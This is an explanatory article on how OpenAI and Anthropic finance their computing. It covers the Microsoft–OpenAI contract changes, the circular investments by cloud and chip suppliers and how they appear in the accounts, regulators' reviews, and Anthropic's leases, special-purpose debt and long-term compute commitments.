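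The right was still a disadvantage for OpenAI. A rival cloud company had to negotiate knowing that Microsoft could take over the contract, and OpenAI could not sign until Microsoft answered.

By October 2025 OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending and hoped eventually to add $1 trillion of capacity a year, according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025), which judged this to be far more than Microsoft would want on its balance sheet. To build this capacity itself, Microsoft would have had to pay for the buildings and chips years before OpenAI paid to use them. If OpenAI had then run short of money, Microsoft would have been left with the hardware and the debts.

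Microsoft was also short of computing for its existing customers. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that Microsoft's executives did not expect the shortage to end until after June 2026. The executives did not say that this was why OpenAI went elsewhere, but OpenAI, whose compute spending tripled in a year, had reason not to rely solely on a supplier that could not meet existing demand. OpenAI was also competing for the same chips with Azure's other customers and Microsoft's own AI products. In its annual report for 2026, Microsoft told shareholders that it might change how it allocates capacity as it deals with these constraints.

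### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to replace its capped-profit structure with ordinary shares, and the two companies settled their other disputes in the same contract. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, which implies that OpenAI was worth $500 billion (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's stake had been 32.5% before OpenAI's latest funding rounds. The 27% stake was worth more than eleven times what Microsoft had invested by the end of the year.

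Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, which left OpenAI free to sign with any supplier. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, which guaranteed Microsoft a minimum amount of business. The announcement gave no timetable for the purchases.

OpenAI's commitment greatly increased the value of contracts that Microsoft had signed but not yet fulfilled. The total rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in a single quarter, and 45% of the new total came from OpenAI, according to Ammon News. OpenAI had therefore committed to pay Microsoft about $281 billion, while its revenue in 2025 was $13 billion.

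Microsoft's exclusive licence and Azure's position as the only cloud for OpenAI's API would still end when OpenAI achieved AGI. An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests to a model, and it is how OpenAI sells to most developers. Under earlier terms, OpenAI could end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI itself, but the new contract required a panel of independent experts to verify the claim.

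Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, it had to stay within compute limits, which were well above the size of the systems that trained the leading models of the time. Microsoft soon invested in Anthropic as well.

### The new terms of April 2026

Six months later the companies removed most of the remaining exclusivity, as Microsoft (2026) announced. The table shows how the main terms changed.

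| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing for OpenAI | Azure only; from January 2025, Microsoft has first refusal | Any supplier, plus $250 billion of Azure purchases | Any supplier; Azure remains the primary cloud |
| Clouds on which OpenAI may sell | Azure | Azure for the API, any cloud for other products | Any cloud, but normally Azure first |
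| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive, to 2030 | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments from revenue | Reportedly 20% | Until experts verify AGI | Same percentage to 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments from revenue | Reportedly about 20% of related sales | Continued | Ended |

OpenAI gained access to customers who keep their data and software on other clouds. It had lost sales by selling the API only through Azure, because companies often prefer to buy a model from the cloud they already use. Amazon, which runs the largest cloud business, had announced its $50 billion investment in OpenAI two months before the change.

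Microsoft stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI, and its income from OpenAI became more certain. Under the October terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have ended once the panel verified AGI. They now continue to 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, unless they reach the cap first. Neither company has disclosed the size of the cap.

### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

OpenAI does not publish its accounts, but its 2025 results leaked in June 2026. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the technology writer Ed Zitron described audited documents that the Financial Times had also verified. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026). It had submitted its prospectus to the US regulator confidentially, so outsiders cannot check the leaked figures against a public filing.

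The documents break down OpenAI's costs by type and list Microsoft's charges under each. The percentages follow from those figures.

| OpenAI's costs in 2025 | Total | Charged by Microsoft | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion | 55% |
| Cost of revenue | $7.5 billion | $6.05 billion | 81% |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion | 9% |
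| General and administrative | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion | 3% |
| All costs | $34.0 billion | $17.2 billion | 51% |

Microsoft thus accounted for about half of OpenAI's spending. The research charge is probably closer to the cost of all R&D compute than to the cost of final training runs, though Zitron takes it to be mostly the cost of training models. Cost of revenue is the cost of serving customers, mainly inference, and may include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue.

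In 2025 alone, Microsoft billed OpenAI almost one and a half times what it had invested in the company since 2019. By then, Microsoft's investment could no longer be paying for most of OpenAI's computing. OpenAI paid Microsoft mostly with money from customers and other investors, such as SoftBank.

OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year, about eleven weeks of charges. Microsoft was still financing some of OpenAI's compute by waiting for payment. By June 2026 the debt had grown to $6.0 billion.

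Microsoft's disclosures support the scale of the leaked figures. The company recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share, according to a Microsoft statement quoted in Zitron's *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI Revenue*. That year includes the second half of 2025, and one would expect a total well above $17.2 billion from a customer growing this fast. In the following quarter, OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion, about 11% of the company's revenue and more than it earned from Xbox, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026).

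By late 2026, OpenAI's freedom to choose its suppliers had therefore done little to reduce its payments to Microsoft. OpenAI's compute budget for the year was $50 billion, or an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, and Microsoft's $10 billion for the quarter is four fifths of that average. The true proportion is lower, because the $10 billion probably includes the revenue share and OpenAI's spending rises during the year. New data centers take years to build, so contracts with other suppliers change OpenAI's spending slowly.

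Microsoft has come to depend on OpenAI too. Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales in the year to June 2026. In its annual report, Microsoft warned shareholders that partners who are also large Azure customers might buy less than it expects, or buy later.

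## Investments by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and the money that returns to them

Other suppliers have made deals like Microsoft's with OpenAI. By late 2026 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to invest in Anthropic, and Amazon and Nvidia had joined Microsoft as investors in OpenAI. Critics call these deals circular, because some of the invested money comes back to the investor as sales.

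### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Amazon began investing in Anthropic in September 2023 through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, usually at a later funding round. By the end of 2025 it had lent $8 billion in instalments, including $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to Game Industry Library. Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider and agreed to train models on Amazon's Trainium chips.

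Amazon and Anthropic signed a much larger agreement in April 2026. Amazon promised $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* reported that Amazon put in $10 billion that quarter, $5 billion more than the first instalment. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), an analysis of the prospectus, reports that the remaining $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon.

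Google had put more than $3 billion into Anthropic by early 2025 and owned 14% of it, according to court filings reported by the New York Times. In March 2026, Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of new shares. It also offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. To get this money, Anthropic must reach targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months and meet conditions in some of its computing contracts. Zinner notes that Anthropic says it has exceeded such revenue targets before.

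The rest of Amazon's investment therefore depends on how much Amazon computing Anthropic takes on, while the rest of Google's depends largely on how much Anthropic sells to customers. Outsiders cannot judge how hard either condition is to meet. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, capacity units and several share prices in the contracts it published, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

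Shortly before its listing, Anthropic projected in its prospectus that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company afterward and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The projection included about $10 billion of shares that Google planned to buy in the private sale alongside the listing. That purchase reduces the $20 billion Google still has to offer by up to that amount.

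Neither company gets ordinary voting rights in return. Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026), a late version of the prospectus, explains that strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but almost no votes. These shares generally become voting shares if the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

### Microsoft and Nvidia invest in Anthropic

In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which would run on Nvidia chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that the companies were "increasingly going to be customers of each other."

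In this deal, Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips and rents them to Anthropic, so Nvidia's investment helps pay for computing that leads Microsoft to buy more from Nvidia. PPC Land's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026) estimates that up to about $206 billion of Anthropic's capacity deals, across all its suppliers, rely on Nvidia's GPUs.

Anthropic's purchases from Microsoft have since grown. Its minimum is now $44.9 billion, through May 2033.

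### Amazon, Nvidia and AMD back OpenAI

Amazon paid $15 billion of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI upfront, and the other $35 billion depended on a stock market listing or a technological milestone. In return, OpenAI extended a $38 billion contract with AWS by $100 billion over eight years and committed to using about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity from 2027, according to Amazon.

OpenAI met neither condition, but Amazon still invested the full $50 billion without waiting for a listing. *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), cites Amazon's quarterly filing in reporting that Amazon paid $13.7 billion during the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion in July. According to the Financial Times, as summarised in *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI* (2026) on the Chinese site 金融界 (JRJ), OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had restricted what AWS could do for OpenAI,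 and Microsoft had considered legal action over the Amazon deal. Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated that contract in April.

Nvidia invested much less in OpenAI than it had first announced. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The analyst firm New Street Research estimated that each $10 billion Nvidia invested would bring it about $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments. The companies still had no binding contract for this plan when Nvidia agreed in February 2026 to buy $30 billion of shares in OpenAI's funding round. CNBC reported that the share purchase did not depend on installing any particular amount of hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that investing the full $100 billion was probably no longer possible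 because OpenAI was preparing to go public.

At the time of the new investment, OpenAI announced that it would use five gigawatts of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. New Street estimates that this would bring Nvidia about $175 billion, almost six times what it invested.

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares at a fixed price, instead of investing in OpenAI. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy or rent six gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years, and in return it received warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI can use the warrants in stages, as it takes more chips and AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the highest of which is $600. At that price the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for them.

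The warrants work as a discount that AMD's shareholders pay for, because new shares reduce existing shareholders' stakes in the company. US accounting rules also treat them as a discount, so AMD must subtract the value of shares it gives a customer from the revenue it reports from that customer. AMD's share price rose by about a quarter on the day of the announcement, which made the warrants more valuable before OpenAI had bought any chips under the deal.

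### Amazon and Anthropic in cash and in the accounts

Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and may invest another $15 billion. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036, an average of about $11 billion a year. If it spends less than the minimum, it must pay most or all of the difference.

The table follows $5 billion, the size of one instalment, through both companies' accounts. It assumes that Anthropic spends the whole sum on AWS.

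| Event | Amazon's accounts | Anthropic's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys $5 billion of new shares | Cash falls by $5 billion, investments rise by $5 billion | Cash rises by $5 billion, with no revenue |
| Anthropic spends $5 billion on AWS | $5 billion of revenue, less the cost of chips, power and staff | $5 billion of expense |
| Investors pay a higher price in a later round | A gain on the shares | No charge for the shares, but a charge for any unconverted notes |

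After the first two steps, Amazon has its $5 billion back, reports $5 billion of revenue and still owns the shares. Its real cost is what it spends to supply the computing. AWS kept $17.8 billion of its $46.0 billion in third-quarter sales as operating income, according to Amazon (2026), so $5 billion of average AWS services costs about $3.1 billion to provide, and AI computing probably costs more. Anthropic has used $5 billion of computing and paid for it with a small stake in itself.

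Amazon holds two kinds of investment in Anthropic, preferred shares and convertible notes, and values them differently. It revalues the preferred shares only when someone pays a new price for similar ones, and it includes the change in its profit. It estimates the value of the notes every quarter but records the gains in a separate part of its balance sheet rather than in its profit, as the filing quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) shows.

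Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion little more than a year later, according to Fortune (2026), and the value of Amazon's investments rose with it. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon converted some notes into preferred shares, and about $16.8 billion of its pre-tax income came from revaluing its stake, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years was half-built on a $16.8 billion paper*. The preferred shares rose from $32.0 billion in Amazon's accounts at the end of March to $92.5 billion at the end of September. Only $10 billion of that increase was new money. The other $50.5 billion or so was revaluation, almost three times AWS's operating income for the third quarter.

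According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), by September 30 Amazon valued its whole position at $238.7 billion, more than 13 times what it had paid and more than twice Anthropic's minimum purchases. The notes made up $146.2 billion of this, although Amazon had originally lent only $6.2 billion through them.

Anthropic records the same notes as debt, so it books a loss when its own value rises. These charges came to $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and, like Amazon's gains, involved no cash. Most of Anthropic's widely reported first-half loss of $80.7 billion came from such charges. Mowshowitz points out that its cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

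Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion on the same day that Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion. Cape Fear Advisors expects some difference, because an issuer's credit affects the value it puts on its own debt, but finds no explanation for a gap of $15.7 billion.

### Whether the deals inflate demand

The first criticism is that suppliers are partly paying for their own sales. When a cloud company reports fast growth, shareholders assume that customers want the product enough to pay for it. If the supplier gave the customer the money, the sale is weaker evidence of demand, but it still encourages the supplier and its competitors to build more data centers. After the AMD deal, Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against overpriced companies, asked why sellers kept subsidizing buyers if demand for computing was really unlimited.

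Critics often compare the deals to the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to young telephone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. When many of those customers failed, the equipment makers lost both the sales and the loans. A supplier that holds shares in its customers can lose in the same way and, unlike a lender, has no claim to repayment.

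The deals also make many companies depend on two developers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in contracts counted by AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). That total excludes computing that Google, Meta and others build for themselves, so the two developers' share of all AI computing is much smaller.

How a supplier would suffer depends on its size. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments to each supplier equals 1.5% of total revenue at Amazon, 2.1% at Microsoft and 4.1% at Alphabet (Google's parent company), but 39% at Akamai, a network and cloud company, and about 23 times the revenue of Nscale, a young data-center company. Losing Anthropic as a customer could ruin a supplier like Nscale. The lost sales would matter little to Amazon, but its investment in Anthropic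 equals about a third of its yearly revenue.

Defenders of the deals reply that outside customers pay for AI and that the chips are in use. In a memo to analysts in November 2025, Nvidia said that the companies it invests in earn most of their revenue from third parties and raise most of their capital elsewhere. Nvidia sent the memo before it bought $30 billion of OpenAI's shares. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers were taking AI capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Jassy has an interest in presenting demand as strong, since Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on data centers and other equipment in 2026.

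The contracts limit how much of the money can be circular. The table compares the total each supplier has invested or promised with what the developer has agreed to buy from it.

| Investor and developer | Investment, including conditional money | Agreed purchases | Investment as a share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic | $33 billion | At least $110.0 billion | 30% |
| Google, Anthropic | About $43 billion | At least $121.3 billion | 35% |
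| Microsoft, Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion | 11% |
| Amazon, OpenAI | $50 billion | About $138 billion | 36% |

Rijo counts $30 billion of Google's funding for Anthropic as dependent on revenue targets, not $20 billion. Google had probably paid the other $10 billion in Anthropic's May funding round, which included $10 billion from cloud companies other than Amazon. Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic also raised its minimum purchases from Google in an amended prospectus, from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

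Even if the developers spent every invested dollar with the investor it came from, roughly two thirds or more of the money for these purchases would still have to come from elsewhere. This weakens the claim that suppliers are simply buying their own products, but it also means that suppliers are relying on money that customers and other investors have not yet paid.

Anthropic's recent accounts support the defenders. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so investors must have paid for at least half of that spending. A year later, according to Zinner, these costs had fallen to 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion out of $16.3 billion, so customers' payments could cover them in full. Most of the money Anthropic had raised was still unspent.

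In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing and made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A company with idle capacity would have little reason to buy more at short notice, so the spending is good evidence that Anthropic is using the capacity it has. It is weaker evidence that customers' payments can keep up with the cost.

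The criticism fits OpenAI better. Its 2025 revenue of $13 billion was less than the $17.2 billion that Microsoft alone charged it, so investors had to pay for much of its computing. But much of that money came from SoftBank, which does not sell cloud computing to OpenAI. OpenAI's funding became more circular in 2026, when Amazon and Nvidia invested a combined $80 billion.

Better evidence on either side would have to come from a few figures that the companies mostly keep private:

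- **Revenue from independent customers.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft use Anthropic's models themselves, and their payments are part of the circle. Cloud marketplaces handled about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes, but most of that money presumably comes from other companies that buy Claude, Anthropic's model, through a cloud they already use. If independent revenue grows as fast as the computing bill, the demand is real.
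- **Payments for unused capacity.** If Anthropic had to pay Amazon or Google because its spending fell below the minimum, that would be a clear sign that the contracts had overstated demand.
- **Prices.** If a developer pays more than customers without an investor pay for similar computing, the investment is hiding a discount or inflating the sales. Anthropic removed some of its chip prices from the published contracts.

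A fall in new investment would be the hardest test of demand. If developers kept buying as much computing with money from customers, the critics would be wrong. No such fall had happened by November 2026, when investors were still adding tens of billions of dollars.

### Suppliers that compete with their customer

Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." All three sell their own AI models. They also sell Claude to their cloud customers and charge Anthropic a fee for it. They can therefore earn from Anthropic's growth through their shares in the company, the computing it buys from them and the fees on Claude sales.

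These roles conflict when chips are scarce. Forlini found that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers might put their own computing needs first. They could also learn how much computing Anthropic needs and how its business works, and use this information to compete with it. Google, for example, must divide its TPUs between Anthropic and its own Gemini models. Owning part of Anthropic gives Google a reason to treat it well, but Google keeps all of the profit from Gemini and only about a seventh of any gain in Anthropic's value.

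Anthropic reduces the risk by using several suppliers and four makes of chip: Trainium, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It manages them as one pool, according to PPC Land, so it can move some work if a supplier fails to deliver, but it would still owe its minimum payments. It can end its main contracts with the three cloud companies only if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it, though it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

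### What competition authorities found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. FTC staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had received large stakes in the developers, rights to share revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to limit what the developers did with others. The contracts also required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud.

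The staff described three possible harms. The partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get computing and skilled engineers, make it costly for developers to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lack. Anthropic later gave its investors a warning close to the third. The staff did not decide in the report whether any of the deals broke the law.

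Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same three partnerships and decided, for a different reason in each case, that it could not treat any of them as a merger under British law. It found in November 2024 that Google did not have enough influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. It ruled out Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in September 2024 because Anthropic's British sales were below £70 million and the two companies' combined market share was too small. Anthropic's worldwide revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so a new investment would probably meet the sales test.

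In its case against Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department asked the court in November 2024 to make Google sell its investments in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the request in March 2025, saying a ban on such investments could have unintended effects on a changing industry, and instead asked for advance notice of future investments.

Amazon and Google have made their largest investments in Anthropic since these decisions. Newsquawk notes that non-voting shares have historically kept such deals outside formal merger review because the investor gains no control. A test of control does not cover a supplier's influence through its contracts. Amazon has few votes in Anthropic, but it supplies the computing capacity on which the next instalments of its investment depend. The FTC has continued a wider investigation of Microsoft, and Bloomberg reported in February 2026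 that the agency had questioned competitors about Microsoft's cloud and AI businesses.

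## Long-term computing contracts, leases and debt

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By November it had signed contracts to pay $900.9 billion through 2045, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The company held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its November listing and a concurrent private share sale raised about $118 billion more before fees. The total, about $250 billion, is a little over a quarter of what it has agreed to pay.

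Anthropic can promise to buy so much computing because other companies pay for the chips and buildings first. A long contract gives a supplier predictable income that it can borrow against. The developer pays later, as it receives the capacity.

The table shows who takes on each part of the cost.

| Arrangement | Who buys the chips | Who borrows | Who loses if demand falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
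| Cloud contract | The cloud company | The cloud company, if its own cash is not enough | The developer, up to its minimum payments; the cloud company if the developer cannot pay |
| Rental on short notice | The data center's owner | The owner, if it needs to | Mostly the owner, once the developer can leave |
| Chip lease | A company set up for the deal | The same company | The developer; if it stops paying, the lenders and any guarantor |
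| Dedicated data center | The developer or a leasing company | The builder of the site | The developer; if it stops paying, the operator, the lenders and any guarantor |

### Cloud contracts

In a cloud contract, a company such as Google buys chips, installs them in data centers it owns or rents, and sells the developer access to them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, lists commitments by Anthropic of $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft. By early November, Anthropic's minimum commitment had grown to $121.3 billion for Google and $44.9 billion for Microsoft.

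Google's $121.3 billion contract runs for 88 months, from April 2026 to July 2033, and averages about $1.4 billion a month, or $16.5 billion a year. Sean calculates averages of $11.0 billion a year for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft, so the three total about $34 billion a year. The payments will probably start lower and rise, because the cloud companies earn the money only as they deliver each block of capacity.

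Anthropic owes these minimums however much computing it uses, so the cloud company loses money only if Anthropic cannot pay. The cloud company could then rent the chips to someone else, though probably for less.

Anthropic has also signed contracts worth up to $86 billion with Nscale and Lambda, which are neoclouds, young companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Unlike Google or Amazon, neoclouds have no large older business to pay for their chips, so they rely much more on lenders and a few big customers.

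### Renting from SpaceX

SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, rents Nvidia GPUs in its Colossus data centers to Anthropic. Under the original May 2026 terms, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deal let SpaceX earn money from computing capacity it was not using.

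The companies have since expanded the deal twice. Its maximum value had reached $84.5 billion by late September, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. By November, the maximum was $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic expects to have all the capacity in December 2026 and pay about $3.1 billion a month from then on, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). That is about $37 billion a year, more than the average annual minimum for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined.

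Most of the $120.5 billion is not a firm commitment. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that either company can give 90 days' notice to end the agreements, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other, so both agreements could be over by the end of May. Even at the full rate, Anthropic would pay less than $19 billion for the six months from December through May.

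SpaceX takes most of the long-term risk that demand will fall, because it owns the GPUs and Anthropic can leave. Anthropic risks losing a large part of its computing within months. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short contract term, so the company may want the chips back for its own models.

According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than similar computing under its multi-year contracts. A developer that signs for many years gets a lower price because it takes on more of the risk.

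### Leasing chips through a special company

For its largest chip leases, Anthropic uses a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to carry out one transaction. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal for just over one gigawatt of Google's TPU systems:

1. Anthropic agreed to lease the systems for five years.
2. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, along with Blackstone and several banks, agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a new company, AI XPV Platform.
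3. The company borrows the money in about 16 stages, buys the racks of chips as they arrive, and leases them to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans. If the rent stops, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

Broadcom, which helps Google design and supply TPUs, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, and its maximum loss is reportedly $29 billion. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It must then pay most of what the guaranteed lenders are still owed.

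The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee, and its lenders are repaid last. They receive 8.5% interest, while the lenders of the largest guaranteed part, $24 billion, receive 5.75%. On $24 billion, that difference of 2.75 percentage points saves $660 million a year in interest. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for only part of this saving, because the guaranteed lenders would be first in line for repayment even without it.

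If Anthropic stopped paying while the whole $34.5 billion was outstanding, and the racks sold for half that sum ($17.25 billion), all of the sale money would go to the guaranteed lenders. Broadcom would pay them the remaining $12.75 billion they were owed, and the other lenders would lose their entire $4.5 billion.

Broadcom also lends to Anthropic more directly. Under another agreement, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent with notes (written promises to pay later) instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement, according to Rijo. The interest is added to the debt every quarter, so at 9%, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.3 billion in three years.

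Forlini puts the rent on the five-year leases at $125.2 billion excluding interest, while the draft prospectus put the leases through Broadcom at more than $160 billion. The difference is probably interest, because repaying $125.2 billion in five equal yearly payments at 9% would cost $161 billion in total.

The news site Forkast counts $71 billion of debt for Anthropic's chip leases, including $36 billion from a second deal that was still preliminary. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers through 2028.

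### Dedicated data centers and Anthropic Direct

Anthropic leases chips itself and puts them in data centers that other companies build and run for it, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. The first of these data centers opened in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*.

Anthropic says its large cloud suppliers were unwilling to provide all the capacity it asked for and increasingly see it as a competitor. Leasing data centers directly makes Anthropic less dependent on these suppliers. It can also reserve a building early and choose the chips later, when it knows more about its needs. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data center's cost, according to Tully, so Anthropic can delay most of the spending.

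Anthropic's main partner is Fluidstack, a company that develops and runs data centers. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build sites with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, the former bitcoin miner TeraWulf builds the data center and Fluidstack rents it for ten years. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for running the equipment. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent, and received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return.

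Anthropic announced this $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its run-rate revenue was below $9 billion. Counting the chip lease, investors have since agreed to lend nearly $50 billion. Broadcom or Google supports all of this debt except $4.5 billion of unguaranteed chip debt, about 9% of the total. Lenders were therefore relying mainly on the credit of two much larger companies. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, but a developer without such partners would probably find it harder to borrow.

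Anthropic's chip leases last five years, but some of its contracts for power and buildings last 20. Under some of them, Anthropic must pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it and must cover fuel costs without a cap. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists one of the 20-year contracts, a lease of about 401 megawatts from TeraWulf in Kentucky. If its business shrank, Anthropic could let a chip lease expire within a few years but might still owe rent in the 2040s.

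### What a gigawatt costs

Parekh estimates, as a rule of thumb, that a gigawatt of AI data-center capacity costs at least $50 billion, including chips, buildings, power and networking. The debt behind Anthropic's projects supports this estimate. The chip deal involved about $34.5 billion for just over one gigawatt, and the building loans come to about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, for a total of roughly $45 billion. The full cost is higher because borrowers usually pay for part of a project with their own money.

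Nvidia's systems cost about the same. New Street's estimate of $175 billion for OpenAI's five gigawatts works out at $35 billion per gigawatt.

Renting costs more in total than building, but the developer pays gradually. Forkast reports that Anthropic will pay Volta Infra, a data-center company in Norway, $10 billion over six years for 133 megawatts with Nvidia chips. That is about $1.7 billion a year. At the same price, a gigawatt would cost about $12.5 billion a year, or $75 billion over six years. If it cost $50 billion to build, the owner would have $25 billion left for electricity, staff, interest and profit.

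### Why the totals for Anthropic differ

When Anthropic published its prospectus in October, it left its total commitments blank, so journalists calculated their own totals. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), for example, counted cloud contracts separately from chip leases. Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion on November 2 and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later.

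| Who counted | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn | At least $475 billion | Cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda |
| 凤凰网, citing Reuters | At least $518 billion | Planned infrastructure spending over ten years, as known before the prospectus |
| Forlini | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of signed contracts, plus $125–150 billion of estimated TPU computing for 2028 to 2031 |
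| Tully | $630 billion | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases |
| Parekh | Up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts, chip leases and up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| Anthropic, November 10 | $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, through 2045 |

Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion also dates from before Anthropic published its own total.

These totals mostly count the same contracts, so they cannot be added together. Three amounts in the October prospectus also partly overlap. Anthropic reported $265.6 billion of minimum purchases at the end of June, $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and about $245 billion of obligations from agreements signed or changed after June.

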